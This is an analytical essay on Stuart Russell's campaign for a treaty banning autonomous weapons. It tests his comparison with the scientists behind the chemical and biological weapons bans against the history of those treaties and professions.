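# Stuart Russell's case for banning autonomous weapons as chemical and biological weapons were banned

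## Russell's argument and where he has made it

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that artificial intelligence researchers should support a treaty banning autonomous weapons, just as chemists and biologists supported the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. Since 2013 he has made this case to diplomats, his colleagues, BBC radio listeners and a House of Lords committee. No such treaty exists. The most recent UN conference on the subject ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to hold more talks but no firm commitment to restrict the weapons, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

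Russell has unusual standing with the people he wants to persuade. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard AI textbook, which more than 1,500 universities use, according to the Bennett School's profile *Stuart Russell*. He also knew something about arms control before he took up this cause. *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, his 2022 essay in Issues in Science and Technology about learning to campaign, mentions that he spent more than a decade working on ways to verify compliance with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

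### What he wants banned

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Russell explains the idea with a chess program. Somebody writes the code and somebody presses "start", but after a few moves the program reaches positions that its author never saw, and it chooses for itself which pieces to take. A weapon can be autonomous without being conscious or malicious, because what matters is that its choice of target depends on what its camera picks up after launch, which the person who launched it could not have known.

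Governments nevertheless disagree about the definition. In June 2023, Russell told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023) that the UN and American definitions nearly match, but that Britain reserves the word "autonomous" for machines that can grasp "higher-level intent" and calls most of the rest "automated". Britain can therefore promise never to build autonomous weapons while giving up only "weapons that may never exist". When AI researchers wrote to the government asking it to consider a ban, the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, answered in 2016 that it was "too soon to ban something we simply cannot define".

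Russell's comparison relies on three older treaties. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but not making or storing them. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons, but has no inspection system. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy them under international inspection. Talks on autonomous weapons have gone on since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty forum in Geneva that decides by consensus, so one state can block a decision. Russell wants a treaty or protocol that legally binds the states that join it. The United States proposed a "non-binding code of conduct" instead in 2021.

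Russell's proposed ban excludes drones that a human pilots remotely. It also excludes missile defence systems, which choose their own targets, because those targets are missiles and not people. He accepts some military uses of AI, such as better detection of surprise attacks, and does not object to defence research in general. He told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that if your taxes pay someone to die in your defence, refusing to help protect that person is hardly a moral position.

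Of the remaining weapons, Russell is most concerned about anti-personnel autonomous weapons, small machines meant to kill people. He thinks autonomous submarines and fighter aircraft raise different questions, including accidental escalation.

### Three claims

The comparison with chemists and biologists contains three claims. Russell tends to run them together, but any one of them could fail without the others:

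- Chemists and biologists supported bans on chemical and biological weapons, and the bans worked.
- Autonomous weapons are like chemical and biological weapons in the respects that matter for a ban.
- AI researchers can help bring a treaty about by supporting it.

A reader could accept everything Russell believes about the chemists and still doubt that an armed quadcopter has much in common with nerve gas. Even someone who accepts that likeness could doubt that defence ministries care what computer scientists think.

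### From accidental targeting to self-interest

Before Russell compared autonomous weapons to chemical and biological weapons, he suggested a rule that computer scientists would adopt for themselves, rather than a treaty. In February 2013 Human Rights Watch, on whose Northern California committee he sat, emailed him to ask for his support for a new campaign against "killer robots". It said such machines might shoot children playing with toy guns, and argued that robots would lack the compassion that sometimes stops soldiers from killing civilians. Russell found the email puzzling. He replied that computer scientists might start with a professional code of conduct, something like "Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans".

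The worry about toy guns had a legal basis. International humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilians and, by extension, weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. A 2013 UN report had warned that autonomous weapons might be indiscriminate in this sense. The CCW was an obvious place to raise the warning because its full title refers to weapons "deemed to be excessively injurious or to have indiscriminate effects".

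Russell came to regard the emphasis on accidental targeting as a strategic mistake. That objection weakens as targeting improves, and the American and British delegations were already arguing that automated target identification would spare civilians by being faster and more precise. Russell replied in Issues in Science and Technology that they were assuming armies would use autonomous weapons much as they use remotely piloted drones. If more parties use them, more often and against different targets, civilian deaths could rise even as accuracy improves. For example, a weapon that makes half as many errors per mission but flies ten times as many missions makes five times as many errors overall.

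Russell did not think the moral arguments weak, but he doubted they would work because governments "distrust the morality and honor of all the other governments". A state that would happily renounce the weapon on principle still has to consider what its rivals will do. He had evidence that people inside the defence world shared the moral objections. Roger Carr, chairman of the arms company BAE Systems, called delegating the decision to kill "fundamentally wrong" in 2016, and the American general Paul Selva told Congress in 2017 that he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of taking human life.

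Russell's remaining argument appealed to national self-interest. He reasoned that AI, by removing the soldier, would allow a lethal unit far smaller and cheaper than a tank or a helicopter, and that nobody would need to supervise each one. He calls such weapons scalable because their killing power grows with the number of units without a matching increase in the number of people operating them. Small, poor or stateless groups could then buy a capacity for mass killing that only major powers now have, and the major powers would lose by it. He often points out that American scientists made the same case against biological weapons to President Johnson in the 1960s.

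### The Geneva talk of April 2015

Russell presented the new argument to governments on 13 April 2015, as one of three invited experts in the opening technical session of a CCW meeting. He was asked to explain autonomy, judge whether the weapons were feasible, and weigh the arguments for and against them.

On feasibility he was out of step with his own side. Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace laureates were saying that such weapons could arrive "within 20 to 30 years", while Russell's robotics colleagues told him "18 months, tops". He went through the components one at a time. Quadcopters and other mobile platforms existed. Software on self-driving cars could already track people and vehicles in video. Programs that played multiplayer games could make tactical decisions of roughly the right kind, and there were plenty of light munitions to carry. A weapon is also easier to build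 than a self-driving car, he argued, because the car must almost never fail while a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough, and a buyer who wants better can send three. (If the failures are independent, three such weapons give a 99.2% chance that at least one succeeds.)

Mark Gubrud, who attended Russell's talk, wrote in The New Atlantis (2015) that Russell "scared the assembled diplomats out of their tailored pants". Gubrud delivered a campaign group's opening statement at the same meeting, so he was not a neutral observer, but his account gives the core of the talk. Russell complained that the whole debate dwelt on near-term systems and whether they would be acceptable. He wanted delegates to ask instead "what is the end point of the arms race", and he called on AI researchers to repair their public image by repudiating the weapons.

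Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch kept a fuller record of the week in *Report on Activities* (2015), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups. According to Wareham, Russell told delegates that defining autonomy was straightforward, and that it should be possible to examine a weapon's software or hardware and judge whether it allowed meaningful human control. By 2023, however, he thought attempts to regulate the software were probably futile, and wanted a treaty to apply to the physical weapon instead.

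Russell meant his argument to persuade the major military powers, but he recalls that the talk made him "extremely popular with the ambassadors from Cuba, Pakistan, and Venezuela" and unpopular with the Americans and the British. He suspects that the United States and Britain wanted to keep military superiority over any enemy who might develop AI weapons. Wareham lists Cuba and Pakistan among the states that had backed a ban before the meeting opened. Only the United States and Israel said openly that they might acquire the weapons. Britain said that it had no intention of developing them, and that they "do not exist and may never exist".

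The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the campaign group for which Gubrud spoke, asked Russell what position the AI community took. Russell could not give one, but he said the field was forming a view because staying silent would put its reputation at risk.

### The open letter

AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" in an open letter released on 28 July 2015, at the opening of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, organised the letter. It was Russell's idea, according to Bill Chappell's NPR report *Researchers Warn Against 'Autonomous Weapons' Arms Race*, carried by KUNR. The signatories predicted that without a ban the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

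The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) makes the comparison with chemists and biologists in two sentences near the end. The signatories wrote that both professions had "broadly supported" treaties that "successfully prohibited" chemical and biological weapons, and that most physicists had supported the treaties against space-based nuclear weapons and blinding lasers. They gave no dates, names or evidence for these claims, which is normal in an open letter, but it leaves "broadly" and "successfully" as unsupported summaries of a good deal of history.

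The sentence just before it gives a motive that has little to do with the victims of war. The signatories said that most AI researchers have no interest in building weapons and do not want others to "tarnish their field by doing so", because a "major public backlash against AI" could deprive society of the technology's benefits. Russell made the same point on NPR that day, saying that the idea of robots hunting people was "repulsive" and could turn the public against AI research and robots generally. This is a respectable professional interest, and it gives a researcher who works on medical imaging and never thinks about arms control a reason to sign.

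Russell uses the comparison with chemical and biological weapons to make two arguments. With researchers, he appeals to their field's reputation, since chemists did not want chemistry to be known for poison gas. With governments, he appeals to security, since the United States gave up biological weapons partly because cheap mass killing would have favoured its enemies. History could support one of these arguments and not the other.

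The number of signatures grew quickly, and counts vary with the date and who is included. NPR reported more than 1,000 at the launch. A copy of the letter on Portside lists 15,178 signatories, of whom 2,274 were AI or robotics researchers. Russell's 2022 figures are 4,667 AI researchers, "including almost the entire leadership of the field", and nearly 27,000 others, while the institute's page now shows a total of 34,378. The 4,667 researchers, about one in seven of those Russell counts, are the most relevant figure for the claim that AI researchers can move governments. That is a large number for a specialised field, but signing did not commit anyone to turn down a contract.

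### *Slaughterbots*

Russell concluded from the publicity that words were not enough. Newspapers kept illustrating the subject with the metal skeleton from the *Terminator* films, which led readers to think autonomous weapons were science fiction, or that the danger was a computer that became conscious and hated people. He wanted a picture of the danger that actually worried him.

The result was *Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute film that the Future of Life Institute paid for. The effects company Space Digital wrote and produced it, according to MediaCityUK's *Space Digital produces US hit short film 'Slaughterbots'*, and Labocine's *Slaughterbots* (2017) credits Stewart Sugg as director and Matt Wood as writer. In one storyline, the head of an arms company holds a cheerful, Silicon Valley-style launch for a tiny quadcopter that kills by firing a shaped charge into the skull. In the other,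 unknown attackers use the quadcopters to massacre members of the US Congress and university students in several countries. Russell appears at the end to warn that the technology already exists.

He presented the film in Geneva in November 2017, at an event that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots hosted during that year's CCW meeting. Cussins (2017), in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*, quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, who argued there that the ban on biological weapons had created so strong a stigma that bioterror attacks were almost unknown "despite treaty cheating". Tegmark's claim is more careful than the one in the open letter, because he accepts that some members may break a ban and thinks it can succeed anyway.

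Millions of people watched the film online, and CNN called it "the most nightmarish, dystopian film of 2017". Many of Russell's AI colleagues thought the sales pitch was real, but the Russian ambassador angrily asked him why they were discussing science fiction and said that such weapons "cannot exist for another 25 or 30 years". Human Rights Watch and the Nobel laureates had given a similar forecast two years earlier, so the campaign's own statements to some extent supported his objection.

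Russell replies that a Turkish manufacturer had unveiled the Kargu, an armed multicopter, earlier in 2017, and that a 2021 UN report described Kargus hunting down retreating fighters in Libya. Turkey disputes that the Kargu was ever autonomous. Russell told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that he had kept the original advertisements, in which the manufacturer promised autonomous hits on human targets.

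Russell counts it as a success that stills from the film *Slaughterbots* gradually replaced pictures of Terminators in newspapers. The Future of Life Institute still uses the name, as in its statement on the failure of this November's talks, *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026).

### The Reith Lecture and Scott's objection

Russell gained a much larger platform in 2021, when he delivered the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual radio series by a prominent thinker. He devoted the second lecture, "The Future Role of AI in Warfare", to autonomous weapons. The BBC recorded it in Manchester on 3 November and broadcast it on 8 December. Russell argued against the weapons, citing the Kargu's use in Libya, but said he was not attacking the morality of defence research.

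Keith Scott of De Montfort University objected to the lecture in a paper, *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, which he presented at a conference on cyber warfare in 2022. He objected partly that the format suggested an open exchange of views, although Russell had narrated and helped create *Slaughterbots*, promoted its 2021 sequel and worked with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. By Scott's timing, Russell spoke for 42 minutes and 41 seconds, or 73.72% of the programme. The ten audience members Scott lists had about seven minutes between them, and the three with defence jobs had less than five.

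Scott expects armed forces to use AI mostly for supply, maintenance, sifting sensor data and planning, with a human still making the decisions, and he also complains that Russell told listeners almost nothing about this. He thinks it naive to stop research on autonomous weapons when adversaries will not, and points out that a country that does no such research cannot learn how to defend itself.

Scott calls Russell an "incredibly-well-informed expert" and concedes that Russell's ethical position deserves respect and may prove valuable in coming years, and that terrorists might use such weapons. He also grants that a lecture is not a debate, and says his main complaint is with the BBC for not staging one.

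This is fair criticism of the broadcast, though 74% is not a surprising share for the person giving the lecture. It does less damage to Russell's argument, because he has no objection to AI in logistics or planning. Leaving them out makes the lecture narrower than its title, but not wrong. Scott is also inconsistent about the threat. He calls it "currently non-existent" about a page after accepting that a Kargu had already been used in Libya. Russell does need to answer the point about defensive research. Biological weapons raise the same problem, because work on a defence can look very like work on a weapon.

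### The appeal to the profession

In the spring of 2022, Russell acknowledged in Issues in Science and Technology that national and international advocacy, public outreach and quiet meetings among experts had "all yielded little progress".

In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of a ban to one of those meetings, at his house in Boston. It produced a compromise that would outlaw only weapons below a certain weight and explosive payload. The model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. The compromise would ban anti-personnel swarms but let the major powers keep their submarines, tanks and aircraft. Russell thinks it is better than nothing, but he is reluctant to concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill, and he credits the "moral simplicity" of the chemical and biological bans with part of their success.

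That is a little awkward for Russell, who had turned away from moral argument and told the Lords the following year that "It is not an ethical issue; it is a common-sense issue". The two positions can be more or less reconciled, since self-interest might bring states to sign a treaty and stigma might then keep them to it. In that case, though, the campaign still needs the moral case, and Russell needs his colleagues to make it.

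Russell ended the essay by asking the AI community to speak out, as physicists did over nuclear weapons, chemists over chemical weapons, biologists over biological weapons and doctors over executions, because "the voice of scientists has mattered on such issues". He wanted the professional societies to take a formal position. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, with 400,000 members, was drafting one, and he was setting up a task force at the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society for computer scientists. He also proposed ethics committees, position papers and debates at conferences.

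Russell told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that the biggest practical problem for a government that wanted autonomous weapons, at least in the United States, was that the most talented AI researchers refused to work on them. He acknowledged that China might not face the same difficulty. When colleagues protest that they have no control over what others do with their inventions, he replies that "doing nothing is a vote in favor of continued development and deployment".

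## What chemists and biologists did about their own weapons

The American Chemical Society, the professional body for chemists in the United States, opposed the Geneva Protocol for 45 years. Governments signed the Protocol on 17 June 1925, and on 3 August that year the society's council met in Los Angeles and passed a resolution against it.

The Auckland Star's *Poison in War* (1925), a short cable sent from New York that week, gives the chemists' reasons. They called the ban "a menace to humanity and to the safety of the United States" and accused pacifists of trying to undermine national defence. They thought that giving up gas would bring back older and bloodier ways of fighting, and that ratification would hinder defence research.

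Many educated people in the 1920s believed that gas was a humane weapon. British army figures, which historians now dispute, suggested that only about 3% of gas casualties had died, a far lower share than among men hit by shells and bullets. The chemists also had interests to protect. At least 500 of the society's members had served in the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service, which was struggling to survive in peacetime, and the war had given chemistry unprecedented public standing.

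In 1926 the society lobbied every US senator. Secretary of State Frank Kellogg met its representatives that November but could not reach a compromise, and in December the State Department withdrew the Protocol after a short debate, without a vote. The chemists' influence on this outcome is hard to judge, because veterans' groups also campaigned against the Protocol, the Senate did not debate it for almost 18 months, and the White House had not secured the support of the army and navy. But the chemists got the result they wanted, and the United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975.

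The society reversed its position only after President Richard Nixon sent the Protocol back to the Senate in August 1970. In September, its board and council voted to support "the recent action of the President" and declared that the new resolution replaced the one of 1925. Alan C. Nixon (1973), then the society's president, recounted this history in a letter to Senator William Fulbright.

By the time of that letter, the society had gone further than the White House. The administration held that the Protocol did not cover tear gas or herbicides, both of which American forces had used in Vietnam. In June 1973 the society's board voted, with one dissent, for ratification without any such reservation, and the council agreed in August. About 70% of the members worked in industry, so the position was not just that of university professors. Charles Price, a former president of the society, presented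 its case to a House subcommittee in May 1974. That November, Price (1974) wrote to ask for the support of Senator Jacob Javits, whose opinion carried extra weight because of his old connection with the chemical corps.

### The petition to President Johnson

Price had opposed the weapons well before his society did. He was one of 22 scientists who signed the covering letter to the petition that Russell cites as a model and describes as a 1966 letter to President Lyndon Johnson against biological weapons. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Petition to President Johnson* lists a letter of 30 August 1966 in which Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, discussed plans for the petition. The organisers circulated it from September and delivered it to the White House on 14 February 1967. By then more than 5,000 scientists, including 17 Nobel laureates, had signed it, according to the organisers'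 press release, *U.S. Scientists Ask Review of Chemical and Biological Weapons Policy* (1967).

Russell is right about the argument that matters most to him. The signatories warned that the weapons "could become far cheaper and easier to produce than nuclear weapons" and would put the means of mass destruction within reach of countries that did not yet have them. Russell makes a very similar case against scalable weapons, but the petitioners were thinking of reckless governments and he is also thinking of terrorists.

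Russell leaves out a lot, though. The petition covered chemical weapons as well as biological ones, and much of it concerned Vietnam. The signatories asked Johnson for three things: a White House study of policy, including possible arms control measures; an end to the use of anti-personnel and anti-crop chemicals in Vietnam; and a declaration that the United States would not be the first to use chemical or biological weapons. In the covering letter, Bloch, Bloch and colleagues (1967) also asked that the United States join the Geneva Protocol. Neither document included a request to stop making the weapons. *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (Nixon Foundation, 2012) also simplifies the petition, describing the signatories as opponents of "any future development of biological warfare".

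Of the 17 laureates, seven were physicists, six were biochemists and only two were listed as chemists, so this was not simply biologists and chemists answering for their own fields.

The petitioners also doubted that a line between chemical and biological weapons, or between lethal and incapacitating ones, would last, so they wanted to defend the barrier against all of them at once. Their prediction turned out to be wrong. Governments banned biological weapons in 1972 and took another 21 years to agree to ban chemical ones. This is mildly encouraging for the compromise reached at Tegmark's house, which would also ban one class of weapon and leave the others for later.

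Donald Hornig, President Johnson's science adviser, received the petition at 11 in the morning and sent Johnson a memo that afternoon. In the memo, *Scientists' Petition on Chemical and Biological Weapons* (1967), he wrote that the group had given the problem "a great deal of responsible thought" and was not just attacking the war in disguise. He suggested that Johnson publicly rule out first use, except for riot gases and herbicides, the same chemicals that the petitioners wanted out of Vietnam.

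Hornig had proposed such a statement before. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had agreed with it but did not want to push it through against the objections of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, unless there was "a clear and urgent reason". The memo ended with two options for Johnson to approve or reject, and he marked neither. The petition reached the front page of the New York Times but did not persuade the president.

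### Microbiologists and Fort Detrick

Many American microbiologists were much closer to the weapons than the petition might suggest. Civilian scientists had helped to organise the army's biological weapons laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland during the Second World War, and the American Society for Microbiology maintained a committee to advise it. The society's later account, *ASM and Biological Arms Control* (2016), describes its members as advising a "Biological Defense Research Program". That name understates the programme's aim of turning germs into weapons, which *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War* (Vogel, 2021) documents in detail.

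At the society's annual meeting in May 1967, a group of members from New York forced a vote on abolishing the committee. One of Detrick's defenders remembered that they lost by about 300 votes to 30. The following winter the Northern California Branch of the American Society for Microbiology sent its members a ballot on the same question, with arguments from both sides. Supporters of abolition complained that Detrick's scientific director could veto the committee's members and that the committee's conclusions were secret. They also pointed out that the society had branches in Mexico and Brazil, and asked what its legal position would be if it advised those countries' armies on biological warfare.

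R. L. Dimmick, who described himself as principally a pacifist, agreed with much of the resolution but opposed it because he thought it committed members by majority vote to a moral position that "has no place in a professional society". The resolution's supporters answered that it raised no ethical or political questions. The debate seems strange now because both sides agreed that the society should not take an ethical view of germ warfare.

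The advisory committee had by then voted unanimously to dissolve itself. According to Vogel, some members found the official tie embarrassing, while others complained that the committee no longer had enough influence at Detrick to be useful. The society's leaders accepted the recommendation in May 1968. Salvador Luria, the society's president that year and an opponent of the Vietnam War, then used his address at the opening banquet to praise the decision as an ethical stand. Members were furious, and at a meeting they voted 172 to 58 to recommend bringing the committee back.

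Luria apologised and arranged a postal vote of the wider council. This time his side argued only about what was good for the society, not about ethics, and won. Russell similarly switched from moral arguments to appeals to national self-interest. The microbiologists' quarrel suggests that a profession can be as resistant to moral argument as a defence ministry.

Some scientists went further than their society. In 1968, 16 of the 20 scientists invited to speak at a Detrick anniversary symposium withdrew after colleagues protested. The society had stopped advising a weapons laboratory, but this was not an endorsement of a ban. In February 1970, three months after Nixon announced his decision to give up biological weapons, the society's council passed a resolution praising it. By March the society was lobbying defence officials about the treatment of Detrick staff who were losing their jobs,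 many of whom were members of the society.

### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up all biological weapons and never be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons. Meselson has the best claim of any scientist to have influenced him, and Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* includes Meselson's account of his role.

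Meselson came to the subject in 1963 as a summer consultant at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. On a tour of Fort Detrick, he asked a colonel why the army made anthrax spores, and the colonel replied that they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was a very good reason not to make them. "What if you could make hydrogen bombs for a dollar a piece?" he asked. The United States could afford expensive strategic weapons and most countries could not, so he thought it would be foolish to introduce a cheap one.

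Meselson circulated papers on chemical and biological weapons for several years without much result. Then Nixon won the 1968 election and named Henry Kissinger his national security adviser. Kissinger was an old friend who had worked in the building next to Meselson's laboratory and eaten lunch in the same kitchen. When the two men ran into each other at Boston airport, Kissinger asked what he should do about chemical and biological weapons, and Meselson offered to write him some papers.

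This is only part of the explanation, which makes the story less helpful to Russell. The National Security Archive, a research library that publishes declassified documents, credits Meselson's studies of the weapons' high risk and limited usefulness, but also describes an administration that urgently wanted to answer public criticism fuelled by the Vietnam War. Vogel similarly reports that an internal review found the research brought political embarrassment for little military gain. The administration also faced diplomatic pressure. Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the policy remained unsettled, according to summaries in the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

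The military's attitude probably mattered a great deal. Meselson recalled that Detrick had trouble getting any of the armed services to want its weapons, because commanders like to know how many aircraft a mission needs and that was hard to calculate for germs. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the programme rather differently, as having "finally reached fruition" after 25 years when Nixon closed it. These accounts can both be true if Detrick had succeeded in making weapons that few commanders wanted. Nixon kept the chemical stockpile, which suggests that the scientists' arguments worked best against the weapons that the generals least minded losing.

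There is better evidence that Meselson changed a smaller decision, about toxins, which are poisons that living things produce but that chemists can sometimes make in a laboratory. Nixon's announcement had not mentioned them. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them, and Kissinger, in his paper for the president, favoured banning toxins from organisms but allowing synthetic ones. Meselson (1970), in *What Policy for Toxins?*, argued for treating all toxins as biological weapons, and in February Nixon agreed.

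Kissinger later told Meselson that a section about Nixon's authority and credibility had persuaded the president. In it, Meselson asked how Nixon could renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism, a line he had borrowed from a Washington Post editorial. Meselson thought of himself as a scientific and military adviser and would not normally have included such an argument. This is his own account, and he knew what had persuaded Nixon only from Kissinger, but it is hardly flattering to scientific expertise, so there is little reason to think he invented it.

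### The chemical industry and the 1993 treaty

American chemical companies lobbied against the Geneva Protocol and, in the early 1960s, for more spending on chemical warfare. By the late 1980s they were helping diplomats write the Chemical Weapons Convention. The public had by then come to associate the industry with pesticides, toxic waste, the 1984 Bhopal disaster in India, and Agent Orange, the herbicide sprayed over Vietnam. Monsanto's share of one settlement over Agent Orange was about $83 million. Opposing chemical weapons was a fairly cheap way for the companies to improve their reputation, and gave them a say in rules that would affect their factories.

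Meselson told Statecraft that Monsanto and DuPont each released an employee from normal duties to work on the negotiations. Inspectors would have to confirm that a factory was not making weapons while protecting its trade secrets. Diplomats did not know enough chemistry to decide by themselves what samples inspectors could take, what they could look at and what records they could ask for.

Companies also refused to supply the army. In 1990 Occidental Petroleum's chemical subsidiary refused to sell the US government an ingredient for a new generation of nerve gas shells. This is probably the closest precedent for the refusals Russell describes among AI researchers, although it came from a company, and the end of the Cold War was weakening the case for the shells anyway.

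By Meselson's account, the drug industry, by contrast, hindered efforts to enforce the ban on biological weapons. In the 1990s governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the American pharmaceutical trade association opposed them. Meselson believes it never consulted its own members. Roy Vagelos, the head of Merck, told him that Merck would welcome verification, but the United States had already pulled out of the talks. The American government also doubted that the proposed inspections would catch cheats, so the trade association may not deserve all the blame.

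### Whether the bans worked

The Geneva Protocol worked like a contract, according to Zanders (2025) in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*. Each party made its promise only to the other parties, and a state that suffered a chemical attack could reply in kind. Iraq had been a party for half a century when it used gas against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s. The later conventions on biological and chemical weapons are stricter, because their members promise never to have the weapons "under any circumstances", whatever anyone else does.

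The Soviet Union, one of the states that had sponsored the Biological Weapons Convention, violated it almost at once and on an enormous scale. It "even expanded its program after it was made illegal", as Meselson wrote after the anthrax attacks of 2001. Soviet biologists were deeply involved. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist in the Soviet Academy of Sciences, pressed the country's leaders to apply molecular biology to weapons, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

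Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and still has none, so it relies on insiders like him to reveal violations. In 2025 the US State Department judged that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes.

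The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better record. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. The work ended in July 2023, when the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile.

States have also cheated on this treaty. Russia probably kept developing its novichok nerve agents for about a year after signing in 1993. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus that the US government said had killed 1,429 people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syrian government forces had kept using sarin and chlorine. In 2025, after Bashar al-Assad's government had fallen, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been part of Syria's chemical weapons programme, far more than Assad had declared. The same year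 it reported finding CS, a riot gas that the treaty forbids as a method of warfare, in samples from the front line in Ukraine.

Meselson thinks that even a treaty without inspections is worth having. He learned from a former Soviet negotiator that governments usually decide in committee whether to pursue such weapons secretly. If a treaty exists, someone from the foreign ministry can ask what will happen to other negotiations when the secret gets out. That may be enough to stop the plan, although the Soviet programme shows that it may not be. The bans made these weapons rarer and more shameful, but Tegmark's version of the claim, which allowed for cheating, is more accurate than the open letter's "successfully prohibited".

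### Whether scientists' support was a cause

Scientists deserve little credit for the Geneva Protocol. Diplomats agreed it with public support, and the largest organised group of American chemists then fought it. Zanders describes Lord Robert Cecil, a British politician, urging the League of Nations in 1921 to consider asking scientists to publish their research on war gases, so that no country could gain an advantage from secrecy. Politicians were putting pressure on scientists, which is the reverse of what Russell has in mind.

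The case is stronger for the two conventions, but it rests on a small number of people. Meselson had a good argument and a friend in the White House, and the chemical companies could solve a problem that the diplomats could not. The effect of the 5,000 signatures is harder to assess. They did not persuade Johnson, but they may have added to the criticism that Nixon's officials wanted to answer three years later. The professional societies, which Russell most wants to enlist, endorsed the American decisions after Nixon had made them, so their support cannot have caused the change of policy. It could still be useful at that stage, as when the chemists pressed the Senate for unqualified ratification.

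Statecraft asked Meselson what he would advise people who work on controlling other weapons today. He said to go to the top, and added that he was not sure he could have done it himself without knowing Kissinger.

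## Whether autonomous weapons resemble chemical and biological weapons

Russell's comparison concerns the consequences of a weapon of mass killing becoming cheap, which also worried Meselson about biological weapons. The comparison is not physical, since a small armed quadcopter has nothing physically in common with nerve gas or an anthrax spore.

### A million weapons and nobody to carry them

Russell (2016), in *Robots in war*, contrasts autonomous weapons with rifles, which are not scalable. A million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people, but only if a million soldiers carry them, and an army that size needs more or less a whole state behind it. Large remotely piloted drones are not scalable either. Russell has heard that each can need up to 15 people to launch, maintain, navigate and aim it, so a thousand might occupy 15,000 people. Autonomous weapons need nobody once they are in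 the air, so a few people can launch as many as they can afford.

Russell told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in 2023 that a landmine costs about £6, and that he imagined an anti-personnel autonomous weapon could cost as little. At that price, a million weapons would cost £6 million, and some armed groups have had far more. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had perhaps a billion dollars, according to Zachary Kallenborn, a drone warfare analyst who debated the subject with Russell in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021).

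The £6 price is probably too low for an autonomous weapon, which needs a motor, camera and computer that a landmine doesn't have. A higher price weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. At £600 each, £6 million would buy 10,000 weapons. Very few people could still use them to carry out a terrible attack, but it would be far less destructive than the hydrogen bomb to which Russell compared the largest launches.

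Russell expects autonomous weapons, once mass-produced, to spread as rifles have. In 2021 he put the number of Kalashnikovs in private hands at 75 million, and in 2023 at about 100 million. He told the Lords that the "sole ownership fallacy" is the assumption that only one's own forces and their allies will have a new weapon. The often-cited benefit of autonomous weapons, that they keep soldiers out of harm's way, lasts only until the other side buys them.

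Russell thinks autonomous weapons would in some ways be worse than nuclear weapons. They would leave valuable property standing, so an attacker would have less reason to hold back. He also wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that a conflict could grow from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand without anyone crossing an obvious threshold.

In 2021, though, Russell knew of no weapons that could fight in large numbers as a cohesive unit. The American demonstrations he mentioned involved at most about 250 drones, which did little more than fly in formation. He thought a well-funded crash programme could produce a true mass swarm in under two years.

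Kallenborn agrees that swarms belong with weapons of mass destruction, but he expects only advanced states to have the most advanced ones. He pointed out that even rich terrorist groups have been bad at making exotic weapons. When Aum Shinrikyo tried to make botulinum toxin, one member fell into a vat of the product and came out unharmed. Russell replied that no company sells germ weapons, while several already sell autonomous weapons. This is a strong answer on proliferation, but it also means that a treaty on autonomous weapons, unlike one on biological weapons, would have to shut down an existing trade.

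### Whether armies can do without them

Nixon gave up biological weapons, which few commanders wanted, and kept the chemical stockpile. Critics of a ban expect armies to be much less willing to give up autonomous weapons. Kallenborn said that armies had abandoned chemical and biological agents partly because they feared the agents would blow back on their own troops. Autonomy has no such drawback, and a weapon that chooses its own target doesn't need a radio link, which an enemy can jam to disable a piloted drone.

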